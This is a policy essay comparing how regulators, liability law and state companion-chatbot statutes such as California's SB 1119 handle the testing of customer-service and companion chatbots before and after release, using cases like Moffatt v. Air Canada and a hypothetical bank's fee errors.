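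Firms that are unsure can apply for the FCA's AI Live Testing, in which FCA staff and a technical partner, Advai, help them assess an AI system that is ready for use with real customers. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were in the first group, announced in December 2025, and the FCA planned to start a second in April 2026. The scheme is voluntary, and taking part does not mean the FCA has approved the system. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators' "wait and see" approach and asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how its consumer rules apply to AI. The Duty may be the most demanding of the three standards, but it does not set a test score that a bank's system must reach.

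### Customers who cannot reach a person

A supervisor can also learn from complaints across a whole industry, as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did in its June 2023 report *Chatbots in Consumer Finance*. The bureau estimated that about 37% of Americans used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and found that the ten largest commercial banks all had one. Customers complained of wrong information and of repetitive exchanges that never led to a member of staff. The bureau also warned that a chatbot might not recognise a message as a formal dispute, which matters because a dispute can oblige the bank to investigate by a legal deadline.

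The report drew on complaints and published material, so it could not show how often chatbots went wrong, and most of the chatbots it described were older and simpler than today's. It identified failures worth testing for that a general AI agency might have missed. But supervision depends on politics. In 2025, Congress cut the limit on the bureau's funding by nearly half.

The EU instead created a legal right through Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since 19 June 2026 and covers financial services that consumers buy at a distance. If a firm uses online tools such as chatbots to explain a product, the customer can insist on speaking to a person before signing the contract. After signing, the right continues only "in justified cases". The directive fills gaps left by more specific laws on particular products, some of which have their own rules.

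This right is more useful to a customer choosing a savings account than a notice that the chatbot is AI, because it lets the customer switch to a person if the conversation goes badly. It helps much less with the bank's ordinary support work, since most people asking about a fee or a refund signed their contracts long ago. It also doesn't help customers who have no reason to doubt a wrong answer, because they will not ask for a person.

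### When a chatbot is a medical device

Health regulators can keep a product off the market until its maker produces evidence, a power that the bank supervisors described here do not use for chatbots. Whether the power applies depends on what the maker intends the product to do. In the United States, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. EU law uses a similar test, and software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs review by an outside body.

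The evidence required rises with the risk. For many devices of moderate risk, the American maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the product is as safe and effective as one already on sale. A new kind of device goes through a separate review, and the riskiest normally need clinical trials. Researchers at Dartmouth College have shown that such a trial is possible for a therapy chatbot. They randomly assigned 210 adults to a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list, and reported in 2025 that symptoms of depression fell further among those with the chatbot. A trial like this measures whether people get better, which is far more informative than whether the chatbot's answers look right. (Staff watched over the conversations, so the result may not hold for a chatbot that nobody supervises.)

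The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, whose advice does not bind the agency, met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA had not authorised any at that point. The advisers considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, then harder cases such as sale without a prescription and use by children. They saw a possible benefit for people who cannot find a therapist, but worried that a chatbot might miss signs of suicidal thoughts. They also discussed trials before sale, monitoring afterwards and ways to bring in a clinician.

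When the law firm AGG reviewed the subject in 2026, there was still no comprehensive federal regime. AGG's *AI Chatbot Compliance* describes further FDA oversight as possible and summarizes the laws states have passed in the meantime. Illinois forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Nevada forbids AI systems to present themselves as therapists or to provide what a user would consider professional mental health care. These laws restrict therapy chatbots without requiring tests, so a chatbot that did well in a trial would face the same restrictions as one that did poorly.

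General wellness chatbots stay outside the device rules as long as their makers promise only to encourage a healthy lifestyle. A company needs evidence to say its chatbot treats depression, but probably not to say the same chatbot helps people unwind after work, even if many of its users are depressed. The FDA can look beyond the label to advertising and other signs of what the maker intends, but how people use the chatbot is weak evidence of that. Nevada's law, by contrast, depends partly on what the user would think.

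This arrangement can put careful companies at a disadvantage. Woebot Health, which spent years developing a therapy chatbot, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Wellness chatbots running on newer models could keep operating.

### Shops, airlines and phone companies

Financial and health regulators can only test chatbots in the industries they supervise. Nobody routinely examines a clothes shop's software. Airlines and phone companies have regulators, but these mainly oversee matters such as flight safety, networks and complaint handling, and do not validate support chatbots before launch. If a vendor sold the same chatbot to a bank and an airline, only the bank would have to expect an examiner to review it.

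General consumer law applies to all customer-facing chatbots. As AGG explains, American law treats a chatbot's statements as the company's own, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers it potentially deceptive for a chatbot to guarantee a refund without good grounds. Agencies like the FTC can investigate any business, but they usually act after customers have lost money and, unlike bank regulators, have no inspectors who visit each company.

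Banks and hospitals can, on average, do people more harm than shops can, so supporters might accept this gap, but the average is a poor guide to particular conversations. A bank's mistake about a card fee may cost €20, while an airline's mistake about a cancelled flight can cost a family more than €1,000. A phone company that wrongly closes an account can cut off someone who depends on the line for emergencies. Air Canada, whose assistant gave misleading information, was in an industry without this kind of supervision.

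Legislators could give a consumer agency the power to examine chatbots in every other industry. The agency would need staff, test methods and a rule for choosing which companies to examine first, which is most of what a general AI law would have to provide. I think the sector-by-sector argument is good for banks and medical devices, but it gives no reason to exempt other industries.

### The validators look up the fee

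Suppose the bank treats its support chatbot as it would have treated a loan model under SR 11-7. Before launch, the bank gives the chatbot to a validation team that did not build it and earns nothing from its release. The team gets the 200 test questions and the approved answers, including one that says card payments abroad are free.

A good validator would ask where the approved answers came from, compare them with the bank's current fees and find the outdated price list.

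Whether regulators require the bank to do this depends on where it operates. In Britain, the Consumer Duty gives it a strong reason to, because charging customers for something it told them was free is a foreseeable harm. In Singapore, MAS will expect controls throughout the chatbot's life cycle from October 2028. In the United States, an examiner may ask how the bank checked the chatbot's answers, but the guidance on this kind of validation no longer covers generative AI, and no specific rule prevents the bank's developers from checking their own work.

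## The case for liability instead of tests before release

Liability law already applies to shops and airlines that no financial or health regulator examines. Supporters of relying on it see no need for an authority to check a chatbot before release. The firm would pay if its chatbot misled someone, and would decide for itself how much testing was worth doing to avoid that.

Supporters of liability mainly argue that the firm knows more than the regulator. A bank knows which of its fees changed in the spring and what its customers usually ask. If it expected to compensate every customer it misinformed, it would have good reason to test its chatbot on those questions. Courts can also keep up with new technology, because they can ask what a careful firm would have done with the tools available at the time.

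The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better than regulation when firms understand their own risks better than officials do. It also costs less to run, because courts only deal with cases in which someone alleges harm. It works less well when a firm could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or would probably never face a claim. A bank can easily pay for its chatbot's wrong answers about fees, but it's much less certain that anyone would make a claim.

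### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page that said the airline did not accept applications after the journey.

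Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, applied for the discount within a week and spent months writing to the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link. Moffatt then filed a small claim in British Columbia without a lawyer.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but did not supply a copy of them.

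Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer, and the airline did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt reasonably relied on the false answer, since customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is right and another wrong. Moffatt lost money by relying on it, because they would not have flown at the last minute had they known they would have to pay full price.

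The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 for its fees, a total of C$812.02. (The damages look C$20 too low, because two of the sums in the decision are each wrong by C$10.)

The finding about reasonable care matters most for testing, but it gives other firms little guidance. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not discuss whether the airline had tested it or how much testing would have been enough. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot was probably a simpler program with stock answers that staff could have checked one by one. A bank can't check every answer in advance if its chatbot writes a new reply each time.

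Other courts do not have to follow the ruling. In a message to fellow legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially.

### When a firm answers for its chatbot

A court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 in a defamation case about ChatGPT, a general assistant. The radio host Mark Walters had sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters faced accusations of embezzlement. The judge's reasons included OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes and the fact that the journalist had not believed the claim. A bank's customer has much better reason to believe what the bank's own chatbot says about the bank's fees.

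English courts would probably treat a bank much as the Canadian tribunal treated Air Canada. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal group, published a statement on liability for harm caused by AI. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce thinks a firm is more likely to be liable if it presents a chatbot as speaking for the firm or publishes the chatbot's output without adequate oversight. Developers of general-purpose models are less likely to be liable for uses they could not foresee.

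The taskforce adds that the negligence may often lie in how people designed, tested and deployed the system, rather than in the false statement itself. Test records therefore become evidence. A bank could show the court the results of testing its chatbot's answers about fees, but would have to explain itself if it had not tested them.

The taskforce's statement is not binding, and 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that few cases have yet reached the courts. Under negligence law, a customer who got a wrong answer from a bank may also lose the case if the bank can prove that it tested carefully.

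### Advertising claims that need evidence

American advertising law leads to testing more directly. A company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim about its product before it makes the claim. If the claim is about how well software performs, the company will usually need a test.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had not tested whether the service performed at the level of a human lawyer or hired lawyers to check the quality and accuracy of its legal features. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits. According to the FTC's case summary, the order also forbids the company to claim without evidence that its product can substitute for a professional service. The company did not admit liability and told reporters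 that the complaint concerned a few hundred customers of discontinued services, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

How much testing this rule requires depends on what the company promises. A bank that advertised its chatbot as being as accurate as its staff would need to compare the two. A bank that only added a chat window to its website would need no comparison, because it made no such claim, although a false answer about a fee could still be deceptive.

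A Texas case shows how much evidence a precise claim can require. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that drafts summaries of patients' records to at least four major Texas hospitals. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general called its figures "likely inaccurate" and settled with it in September 2024. Under the settlement, Pieces must explain clearly what its measures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its error rate and said the settlement was not financial, Healthcare Dive reported.

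If the advertised rate means severe errors per summary, a tester would need about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries with no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. But checking 300,000 of them at two minutes each would take 10,000 hours. A company can avoid that work by advertising a more modest figure or none at all.

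The FTC continued to enforce the rule after the change of administration in January 2025, finalising the DoNotPay order in February and another against Workado in August. Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but testing put the figure at 53% for general-purpose content. *AI Chatbots* (2025), a November guide from the law firm Wiley, advises companies to test and monitor their chatbots continually, and notes that the FTC had ordered chatbot operators to provide information about their practices.

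The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a review of FTC orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. That order concerned what Rytr's customers might do with the tool, whereas the DoNotPay and Workado cases concerned the companies' claims about their own products. Setting the Rytr order aside did not remove the requirement that companies have evidence for such claims.

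### Product liability in Europe

Under product liability law, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends this rule to software, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A bank that built a chatbot for its own use could count as the chatbot's manufacturer.

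The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume that the product is defective in any of these cases, unless the company proves otherwise:

- the company fails to disclose relevant evidence
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage

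A court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely.

The company cannot use a contract term to exclude its liability, and a warning does not make a defective product safe. It also remains responsible for defects in software updates under its control. One defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. The company's own ignorance is not enough, so this defence would not help a company that skipped a well-known test that could have revealed the defect.

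These rules would still not help a customer whom the bank's chatbot misled about a fee, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The customer could bring a claim under national contract or negligence law, but without the directive's presumptions.

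The directive also says that information is not a product, which could defeat some claims even when someone is hurt. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the old rules to an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot differs from a newspaper because its software generates the advice. The new directive does not say whether a dangerous answer from a chatbot is defective software or wrong information.

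In May 2025, an American federal judge faced a similar question in a lawsuit over the companion app Character.AI. The judge let the product liability claims go ahead so far as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it.

### British and American proposals

British product liability law covers less than the EU directive. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that the strict liability rules typically apply only to AI inside a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. The Law Commission's *Product Liability* (2025) says that the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which contains those rules, is "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI.

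In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation on changing product liability law. Its main proposals, listed in *Product liability*, would extend the law to software and AI systems and add compensation for destroyed data. They do not include compensation for purely financial loss. The commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

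Many American states are also considering chatbot liability. *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* (Hanson, 2026) reported in April that three other states had already passed protections. In New Jersey, a bill introduced on 5 October 2026 would expressly allow product liability claims over chatbots. An Assembly committee approved it two weeks later and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, according to *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* by EPIC, a privacy group. The bill's supporters say it is based on a model bill that EPIC wrote with two other organisations. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) sets out liability for "injuries", a word that fits physical or psychological harm better than a wrong fee.

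The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), a bill sent back to the House Rules Committee in March 2026, would make providers liable for injuries even if they had taken all reasonable care. Test records would then be no defence in court, although testing would still save the provider money if it prevented enough injuries. NetChoice presents the technology industry's objections in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois HB5044, the Chatbot Liability Act* (2026), denying that AI systems are products and arguing that existing fraud and negligence laws are enough.

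The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A222A* (2025) would do more for the bank's customers by imposing liability for misleading or incorrect chatbot information that causes "financial loss or other demonstrable harm". But it exempts harm that the company substantially or completely cures within 30 days of being notified. That exemption would encourage quick refunds but weaken the incentive to test, because a bank could wait for complaints and repay only the customers who made them.

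### Legal protection for companies that test

Some laws reward testing with a safe harbour, which shields a company from liability if it has taken stated steps. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including red teaming, or if it finds the violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and must first give the company 60 days to correct the problem.

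This protection gives the bank little reason to test its chatbot's answers about fees. Using an outdated price list is not a banned practice, and customers cannot sue under the act anyway.

Utah's safe harbour, passed in 2025, covers only mental health chatbots but requires much more. The supplier must write a policy, file it with the state's consumer protection division, follow it, and keep records on matters such as the underlying model and the training data. The policy has to explain how licensed therapists take part in development and how the supplier tests the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards. The tests are meant to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist would.

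A similar rule for banks could require a comparison with branch staff's error rate. But it would attract only banks that expected lawsuits, because a defence is worth little to a company that nobody is likely to sue.

### Whether a customer would sue

The figures from Moffatt give a rough idea of when a claim is worth making. Assume that customers pay a C$125 fee and get it back if they win, but receive nothing for their time. On average, suing pays if:

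chance of winning × (loss + fee) > fee + value of the customer's time

| Customer's loss | Chance of winning needed if time costs nothing | Chance needed if the case takes ten hours at C$30 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| C$20 | 86% | Not worth suing, even if certain to win |
| C$200 | 38% | Not worth suing, even if certain to win |
| C$650 | 16% | 55% |

In a cheap tribunal that people can use without a lawyer, a customer who has lost C$650 and kept a screenshot might reasonably sue. A customer who has lost C$20 would be suing on principle, and so would one who has lost C$200, once their time is counted. If customers needed a lawyer, even a C$650 loss would rarely be enough to justify suing.

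Whether testing saves the company money depends on how many customers would sue and win. Suppose a faulty chatbot would cost 1,000 customers C$650 each, and 100 hours of testing would prevent those losses. The more thorough tests in Singapore's pilot took about that long. At C$150 an hour, the testing would cost C$15,000. Each successful claim would cost the company C$775, including the fee, so testing would pay for itself if at least 20 customers, or 2%, sued and won.

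That bar is higher than it may sound, because those customers would have to notice the mistake, have proof of what the chatbot said and persist. Moffatt's dispute took 15 months from the first application to the ruling. If the company expected only ten successful claims, it would spend no more than C$7,750 on prevention, even though its customers stood to lose C$650,000.

### Regulators, class actions and bad publicity

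Defenders of liability can answer that companies face regulators as well as individual lawsuits. A regulator can bring a case on behalf of everyone affected, and penalties can be much larger than the loss. The Texas consumer law used against Pieces allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). If a court counted each misled customer as a violation, misleading 1,000 customers could cost a company up to $10 million. But Pieces paid no penalty, and DoNotPay paid $193,000. For a company that thought it had a 5% chance of paying $193,000, the expected cost would be $9,650, which is still less than the cost of testing in the example above.

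Class actions combine small claims, so they could make a company pay for losses that nobody would pursue alone, although legal costs could use up much of the money. But many American banks' contracts send disputes to private arbitration and bar class actions. The Law Commission is starting to examine whether to create a class actions regime for British consumers, according to Mondaq's *The Law Commission of England and Wales announces a review*, but any such regime is probably years away.

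Bad publicity may be the best of these replies. Air Canada had to pay only C$812, but news organisations around the world covered the case, and lawyers still use it to warn clients about chatbots. A bank's managers might well pay for testing to avoid the same embarrassment. But publicity, like lawsuits, depends on someone discovering the mistake. Moffatt found out because the airline refused the refund, but a customer could much more easily miss a small card fee.

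### What the bank would choose to test

In the earlier example, a bank's chatbot says that card payments abroad are free. Over a year, 10,000 customers believe it and pay €20 each in fees they did not expect. If 300 of them notice and complain, the bank refunds €6,000 and keeps €194,000. A bank that cared only about money would not spend €15,000 on testing to prevent this, and might be slow to correct the answer.

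Suppose the same chatbot gives the wrong deadline for disputing a card payment, and 1,000 customers lose €650 each because they apply too late. They know something has gone wrong because the bank has rejected their disputes. If 24 of them recover their losses, the bank pays out €15,600, more than the cost of the testing. Liability would give this bank a reason to test what its chatbot says about deadlines, but not what it says about fees.

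## The case for assessing companion chatbots and exempting customer service

Liability law compensates people only after they have been harmed, which is little help to parents whose child has died. Some American legislators therefore want duties that apply before release, but only for companion chatbots. They would start with protections for children and exempt customer service chatbots.

They argue that an emotional relationship gives a chatbot far more influence than a help desk has. A customer who asks a bank about a fee usually leaves once they have the answer, but someone who talks to a companion every night may tell it things that nobody else knows and may trust its advice over a parent's. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2026) accepts that companions can comfort people but warns of harm, especially to children. An earlier analysis for the California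 Legislature argued that tactics for drawing lonely users back can amount to emotional manipulation and deepen their dependency. The companies' interests also differ, since a companion app often earns more the longer people stay, while a bank saves money when a support conversation ends.

The evidence that companion chatbots do the worst harm comes largely from individual cases and lawsuits. These show how serious the harm can be, but not how common it is.

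### What Adam's Law requires

California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. According to MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026), it was one of 13 new laws to protect children online. The name refers to Adam Raine, who had talked with ChatGPT for months before his suicide in 2025, at the age of 16. Raine's parents sued OpenAI. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so a law limited to products sold as friends would not cover it. SB 1119 instead uses the definition in an earlier Californian law, SB 243, which covers chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs".

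The text of SB 1119, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), puts the duty to assess risk on operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in California, if they allow users under 18. An operator that keeps children out must still check ages and publish a description of how it does so. From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before it releases a new companion chatbot or an update that materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. The assessment covers four kinds of harm:

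- foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a "reasonable child"
- highly offensive intrusions on privacy
- unlawful discrimination

The operator must write down "a summary of the results of any evaluation of each covered harm" and describe the methods used. It must cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, describe any tests of its own and name the kinds of experts who helped. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests. That requirement should push companies to write tests for their own products, although the word "any" leaves it unclear whether they have to test for every harm.

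The operator must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it found, so a company that looks for few risks will have few that it must reduce. The law requires a documented risk assessment rather than a licence, since no authority has to see the assessment before launch and there is no pass mark.

The law is more specific about how the chatbot behaves with children. Operators must take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of conduct, including encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks, and asking for money to keep the relationship going. The list also includes "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", one of the few legal provisions anywhere to address sycophancy so directly. By default, a child can use the chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day. By 2028, operators must also test whether children and parents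 can find and use the safety controls. This is the only test with real users that the law clearly requires, and it does not cover the chatbot's conversations.

An operator also needs an independent audit by 1 January 2029, or before launch if its chatbot comes out after that date. It needs another every two years, and before releasing any update that its own assessment shows to be riskier for children. The auditor reports on whether the company has followed suitable policies and describes the tests it ran on its safeguards. The public sees only a summary. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from audits until 2032, so a small companion app could rely on its own assessments for more than four years.

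SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit rules, and which one applies depends on whether a separate law, AB 1405, takes effect by January 2027. According to a news report by Ramos, the governor has signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The version that will then apply drops the requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers harm can sue over a missing safeguard, such as a crisis procedure, but not over a missing risk assessment.

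### Disclosure and crisis procedures in other states

Most of the other companion laws do not go this far. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to disclose that a companion is AI if a reasonable person might think it human. Operators must also remind known minors every three hours to take a break, though SB 1119 replaces the provisions on minors. Before anyone can use the chatbot, the operator must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and referring users to crisis services, but doesn't have to show that the procedure works.

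Colorado's law applies from January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) lists disclosure, age estimation, protections for minors, a crisis procedure and a yearly report, but no test before release. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office can require extra metrics in the yearly report to show whether the safeguards work. These metrics could amount to test results, but the first reports are due in July 2027, after people have started using the chatbots. The state also doesn't seem to plan much checking of its own, since a fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly (2026) projects that the law will need no extra money or staff.

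In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) compared the laws that states had passed by 1 September, before the governor signed SB 1119. All 12 require disclosure and a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Most protect minors, and several forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals. The three lawyers do not list testing before release among the common requirements.

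| Law | Required before release | Main duties during use | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1119 | Written risk assessment if children may use the chatbot; later, audits for large companies | Limits on time, flattery and advertising for children | Exempt through SB 243's definition |
| California, SB 243 | Crisis procedure | Disclosure, yearly report from July 2027 | Exempt if that is the chatbot's only use |
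| Colorado | Crisis procedure | Disclosure, age estimation, yearly report | Exempt if that is its main purpose |
| The ten other state laws | Usually a crisis procedure | Disclosure; extra protection for minors in eight | Business uses exempt in nine |

Of the laws that don't mention testing, Connecticut's comes closest to requiring it. It forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. A company would struggle to know what its chatbot is capable of without testing it, and a court might ask why it had not done so.

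Federal regulators have asked companies about testing but have not required it. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they measure, test for and monitor harm to children before and after release. The answers could show whether companies already do what SB 1119 will require. The public may wait a long time to see them, since the FTC began a similar study of social media companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

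Parents and companies criticise these laws from opposite sides. In *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026), parents object that words such as "reasonable" and "technically feasible" leave too much to the companies. EPIC and two other groups have asked for stronger rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce complains that Colorado has published no estimate of what its rules will cost businesses, and asks for at least 12 months to comply. The parents' complaint is more relevant to testing, because without a measure of success nobody can tell a reasonable safeguard from a token one.

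### "Used only" and "primarily designed"

The exemptions for customer service look similar but could produce different results. SB 243 exempts a chatbot that is "used only for customer service" or certain other business purposes. Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), as the House amended it in April, exempts a chatbot "primarily designed to provide commerce-related or transactional assistance", including product recommendations, payments and customer support. The bill changed again before it passed, but Tobey and colleagues confirm that the final law has an exception for business uses.

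An ordinary support chatbot is unlikely to count as a companion chatbot under either wording. The classification is less clear when a company gives it a name, a cheerful personality and a memory, so that it asks a returning customer how the new job is going. SB 243's definition mentions human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship over several conversations, and this chatbot has both.

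| Chatbot | California's "used only" | Colorado's "primarily designed" |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about fees and remembers nothing | Exempt | Exempt |
| Bank support with a personality, memory and small talk | Doubtful | Probably exempt |
| Shop's "style friend" that also discusses teenagers' private lives | Probably covered | Exempt if selling is its main purpose |
| General assistant that a phone company gives its subscribers | Probably covered | Probably covered |

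California's wording is stricter, but it doesn't specify whose use counts. The bank uses the chatbot only for customer service, while a lonely customer may use it for companionship. If the bank's use counts, the exemption applies however personal the conversations become, but if the customer's does, a single personal conversation could end it. Any bank would find that hard to plan for. Bass, Berry & Sims, a law firm, advises companies to check whether any of their consumer-facing chatbots might count as companions.

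In Colorado, the exemption matters even for a chatbot that only logged-in customers can use. Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a service can count as accessible to the general public even if people must sign up or pay for it.

### Whether purpose or behaviour should decide

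A rule based on purpose is easy to apply because a company knows why it is building a chatbot before it writes any code. But the rule is also easy to exploit. Colorado senators considered another exemption, in the General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*, for some features inside other software that are "not designed to simulate emotional companionship". A company could truthfully say it didn't design a feature to do this, even if the language model readily simulates companionship when a customer invites it to.

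A rule based on behaviour follows the harm more closely, but a company would have to test its chatbot to find out whether the law required an assessment. Both states already accept this difficulty in other exemptions. SB 243 exempts a video game character only if it can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation about anything outside the game. The Colorado House text has a similar condition for chatbots on narrow topics. Neither state attaches such a condition to customer service, so a game character that talks about self-harm can lose its exemption while a bank's chatbot that does the same keeps it.

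Legislators could combine the two, as China did by exempting customer service only while it involves no continuing emotional interaction. To check a bank's chatbot, testers might play customers who confide in it, return the next day and ask for its friendship. If the chatbot steers all of 59 randomly chosen attempts back to banking, the bank can be 95% confident that it would fail to do so less than 5% of the time. At ten minutes each, the attempts would take only about ten hours. The result might not hold for real customers, who may be subtler or more persistent than the testers' script.

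### What the exemption saves and what it loses

The best reason to exempt customer service is that many of the duties make no sense there. Under SB 1119, a shop would have to check customers' ages, or treat them all as children, before its chatbot could tell them its opening hours. Parents would get controls over how long their children could use a chatbot that handles refunds. The age checks could also make companies collect personal information they wouldn't otherwise need.

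Without the exemption, the cost would fall on far more companies, many of them small. Even with the exemption, an analysis for the California Assembly recorded objections that SB 1119 was too burdensome and would cost start-ups disproportionately. In Colorado, banking groups were among those that asked the attorney general to reconsider the draft rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, though the rules also cover automated decisions such as lending.

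Lower stakes are a weaker reason to exempt customer service. Most support conversations are short and harmless, but a bank hears from people who are deep in debt, and some of them will be desperate. The exemptions cover the simple duties as well as the demanding ones, so neither state's companion law requires the bank's support chatbot to give a crisis line number to a customer who mentions suicide. A crisis procedure doesn't need age checks or parental controls, and legislators could require one for every chatbot that accepts free text.

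Lawmakers could also extend the rules on flattery and spending pressure to customer service chatbots. A sales chatbot that praises a customer's judgement while talking them into an expensive loan uses some of the tactics that SB 1119 tries to keep away from children. Colorado's exemption is especially generous here because it expressly includes product recommendations, where a company has the most to gain from steering its customers.

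Removing the whole exemption would do much less for the accuracy of answers. The companion laws mainly address dependence, sexual content and self-harm, so a chatbot could comply with nearly all of them and still state every fee incorrectly.

### The bank gives its chatbot a personality

The bank's support chatbot would be exempt in both California and Colorado as long as it only answered questions about fees, disputes and refunds, even if its users included 15-year-olds with savings accounts.

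The bank's marketing team then names the chatbot Mia, gives it a memory and lets it chat about school and friends. Colorado would probably still exempt Mia because its main purpose is customer support. In California, the bank could lose the exemption. If it did, from July 2027 it would have to assess the risks to children before releasing the new version.

That assessment would have to consider foreseeable financial harm, such as the small fees a teenager might pay on a school trip after Mia wrongly says that card payments abroad are free. A careful bank might therefore test Mia's answers about fees, at least for its youngest customers. But the law sets no error rate, and a family could not sue over a few dollars because claims for financial harm must exceed $1,000.

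The bank could avoid the assessment by switching off the chatbot's memory and small talk. A lonely teenager would then be less likely to depend on it, but it would still tell them that card payments abroad are free.

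## Whether testing the underlying model covers the chatbots built on it

A bank's support chatbot usually runs on a model that the model's developer has already tested, sometimes with a government's help. If those tests also covered the finished chatbot, the bank could skip most of its own, and officials could supervise a few developers instead of thousands of businesses. China partly relies on this idea in offering a simpler process for applications that run on a model already on file.

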